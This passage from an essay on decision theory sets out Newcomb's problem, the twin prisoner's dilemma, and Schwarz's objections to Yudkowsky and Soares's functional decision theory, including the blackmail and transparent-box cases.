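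Neal also thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works, but reaches this view within causal decision theory. A realistic predictor would rely on statistical differences between groups of people, and Ruth should then take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate her thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, Ruth can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

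Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be the real Ruth or the predictor's simulation of her, and in either case wants the real Ruth to be rich. Taking one box then has a 50 per cent chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, while taking both has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the real Ruth an extra $1,000. So causal decision theory recommends taking one box. The argument relies on a credence about which of the two she is, and dadadarren rejects all such self-locating credences.

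### A twin in another room

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Suppose Ruth and her twin are deterministic, reason in exactly the same way, and choose in separate rooms without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast.

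If Ruth is a causal decision theorist, she defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too. A functional decision theorist cooperates because the twins are carrying out the same procedure, so it returns the same choice for both. Under either of these theories, each twin gets $1,000,000.

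The theories still disagree in this case, even though nobody has analysed Ruth as a machine, so the conflict in Newcomb's problem doesn't come from the predictor's mechanistic analysis. dadadarren could answer that Ruth has to see herself from outside to know that her twin will match her. But she only needs to know that they reason alike, and she can know this while her decision is still open.

The twin case is also a problem for the other two attempts to dissolve Newcomb's problem. In Fearful's game, one player freely sets the probabilities of her own choice, and the other player's choice follows. Either twin could claim to be the first player, but they can't both be. Their choices match because of how they both reason, which is again a third factor missing from Wolpert and Benford's two games.

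Slezak regards Newcomb's problem as a prisoner's dilemma against oneself. But if the two players can't choose differently from each other, only two outcomes are possible, and both players prefer the one in which they cooperate, so the choice looks easy rather than paradoxical.

Neal's argument about simulations does not help the causal decision theorist here. Even if Ruth didn't know which twin she was, neither twin's choice would cause the other's.

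### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A causal decision theorist works out what cooperating is worth by holding her twin's choice fixed, so she has to consider cases in which the twins choose differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think her theory goes wrong here, because she knows that the twins will choose alike.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz answers that we can suppose someone acts differently without supposing anything impossible. We can imagine that a small difference in Ruth's brain leads her to cooperate while her twin defects. Functional decision theory, by contrast, requires Ruth to suppose something mathematically false, because her decision function can return only one answer to this problem.

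Schwarz has several objections to this. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function returned "both", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Ruth would also remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false, so her credences would no longer obey the rules of probability. It is also unclear how much else she should change, such as whether a function that gave a different answer to this problem would give different answers to others.

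Program A had the same difficulty when Löb's theorem led it to take the five, because it had no sensible way to suppose that it took the ten. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method, but regard the gap as technical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may turn out to be necessarily true. The comparison helps while Ruth doesn't know what her function returns, but it helps much less with a program that has already proved what its own function returns.

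For now, their theory assumes that the agent starts with a diagram of what depends on its decision function. The diagram is easy to draw for two boxes and a predictor with a model of Ruth. A program that had to derive the diagram from its own code would still have the problem that made program A fail.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents exist, and an accurate predictor would probably have filled the box for one. But the supposition is about what kind of agent to be, and Ruth was asking what to do.

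### Designing an agent and choosing as one

An engineer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it can influence what goes into the opaque box, so even a causal decision theorist would build an agent that takes only that box. Ruth chooses after the predictor has gone and can't change what is in the box, so a causal decision theorist thinks she should take both boxes. These answers are consistent because the engineer and Ruth can affect different things.

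dadadarren is therefore right that designing and choosing are different questions, but this doesn't make the problem inconsistent. Ruth can wish that she had been the kind of person who takes one box and still ask what to take now. What remains in dispute is whether the engineer's answer should settle hers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should. If it is rational to commit oneself to an action in advance, they argue, it is also rational to act as though one had. They also think that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use, whereas a causal decision theorist who expected to face predictors would want to change how she decides.

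Functional decision theory is hardest to accept when the agent already knows what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if it expects Ruth to leave the $1,000 in the first when she sees the million. If Ruth sees the million, causal and evidential decision theorists would take both boxes in her place, but a functional decision theorist would leave the $1,000, because people who would take it hardly ever see a full second box.

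Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to blackmail. A blackmailer tells an agent that unless she pays him $1,000, he will publish information that would cost her $1,000,000. He makes the threat only if he predicts that she would pay, so an agent who would refuse is blackmailed only when he predicts wrongly. If that happens 0.09 per cent of the time, she loses $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for an agent who would pay. Under functional decision theory she should therefore refuse, even after receiving the threat. If mistakes are more common than one in a thousand, she should pay.

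Schwarz finds this advice insane. In his version, the blackmailer wants only $1, and the victim is certain that she will never face a similar threat again. A different kind of person would probably have been left alone, but Schwarz thinks that makes no difference now, because the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He concedes that he can't prove this from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

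He does challenge their claim that followers of functional decision theory end up better off, which he thinks depends on the comparison. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do better, but those who would refuse may do better over whole lifetimes because they receive fewer letters. If someone punished followers of functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because they think the outcome should depend only on what the agent does or would do in the problem itself. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the agent can't control.

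In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. He then has a worse life than a causal decision theorist in his position. His disposition had no influence on his father, so an engineer who cared only about how well the man did would have no reason to build him to follow functional decision theory.

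Schwarz suggests that an engineer could get many of the benefits by changing what an agent cares about. Suppose Ruth follows causal decision theory but cares about her twin's money as much as her own. If her twin cooperates, cooperating gives them $2,000,000 in total and defecting gives them $1,001,000. If her twin defects, cooperating gives them $1,001,000 and defecting gives them $2,000. She therefore cooperates whatever she expects her twin to do, without supposing anything impossible. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks people almost never face a choice like that.
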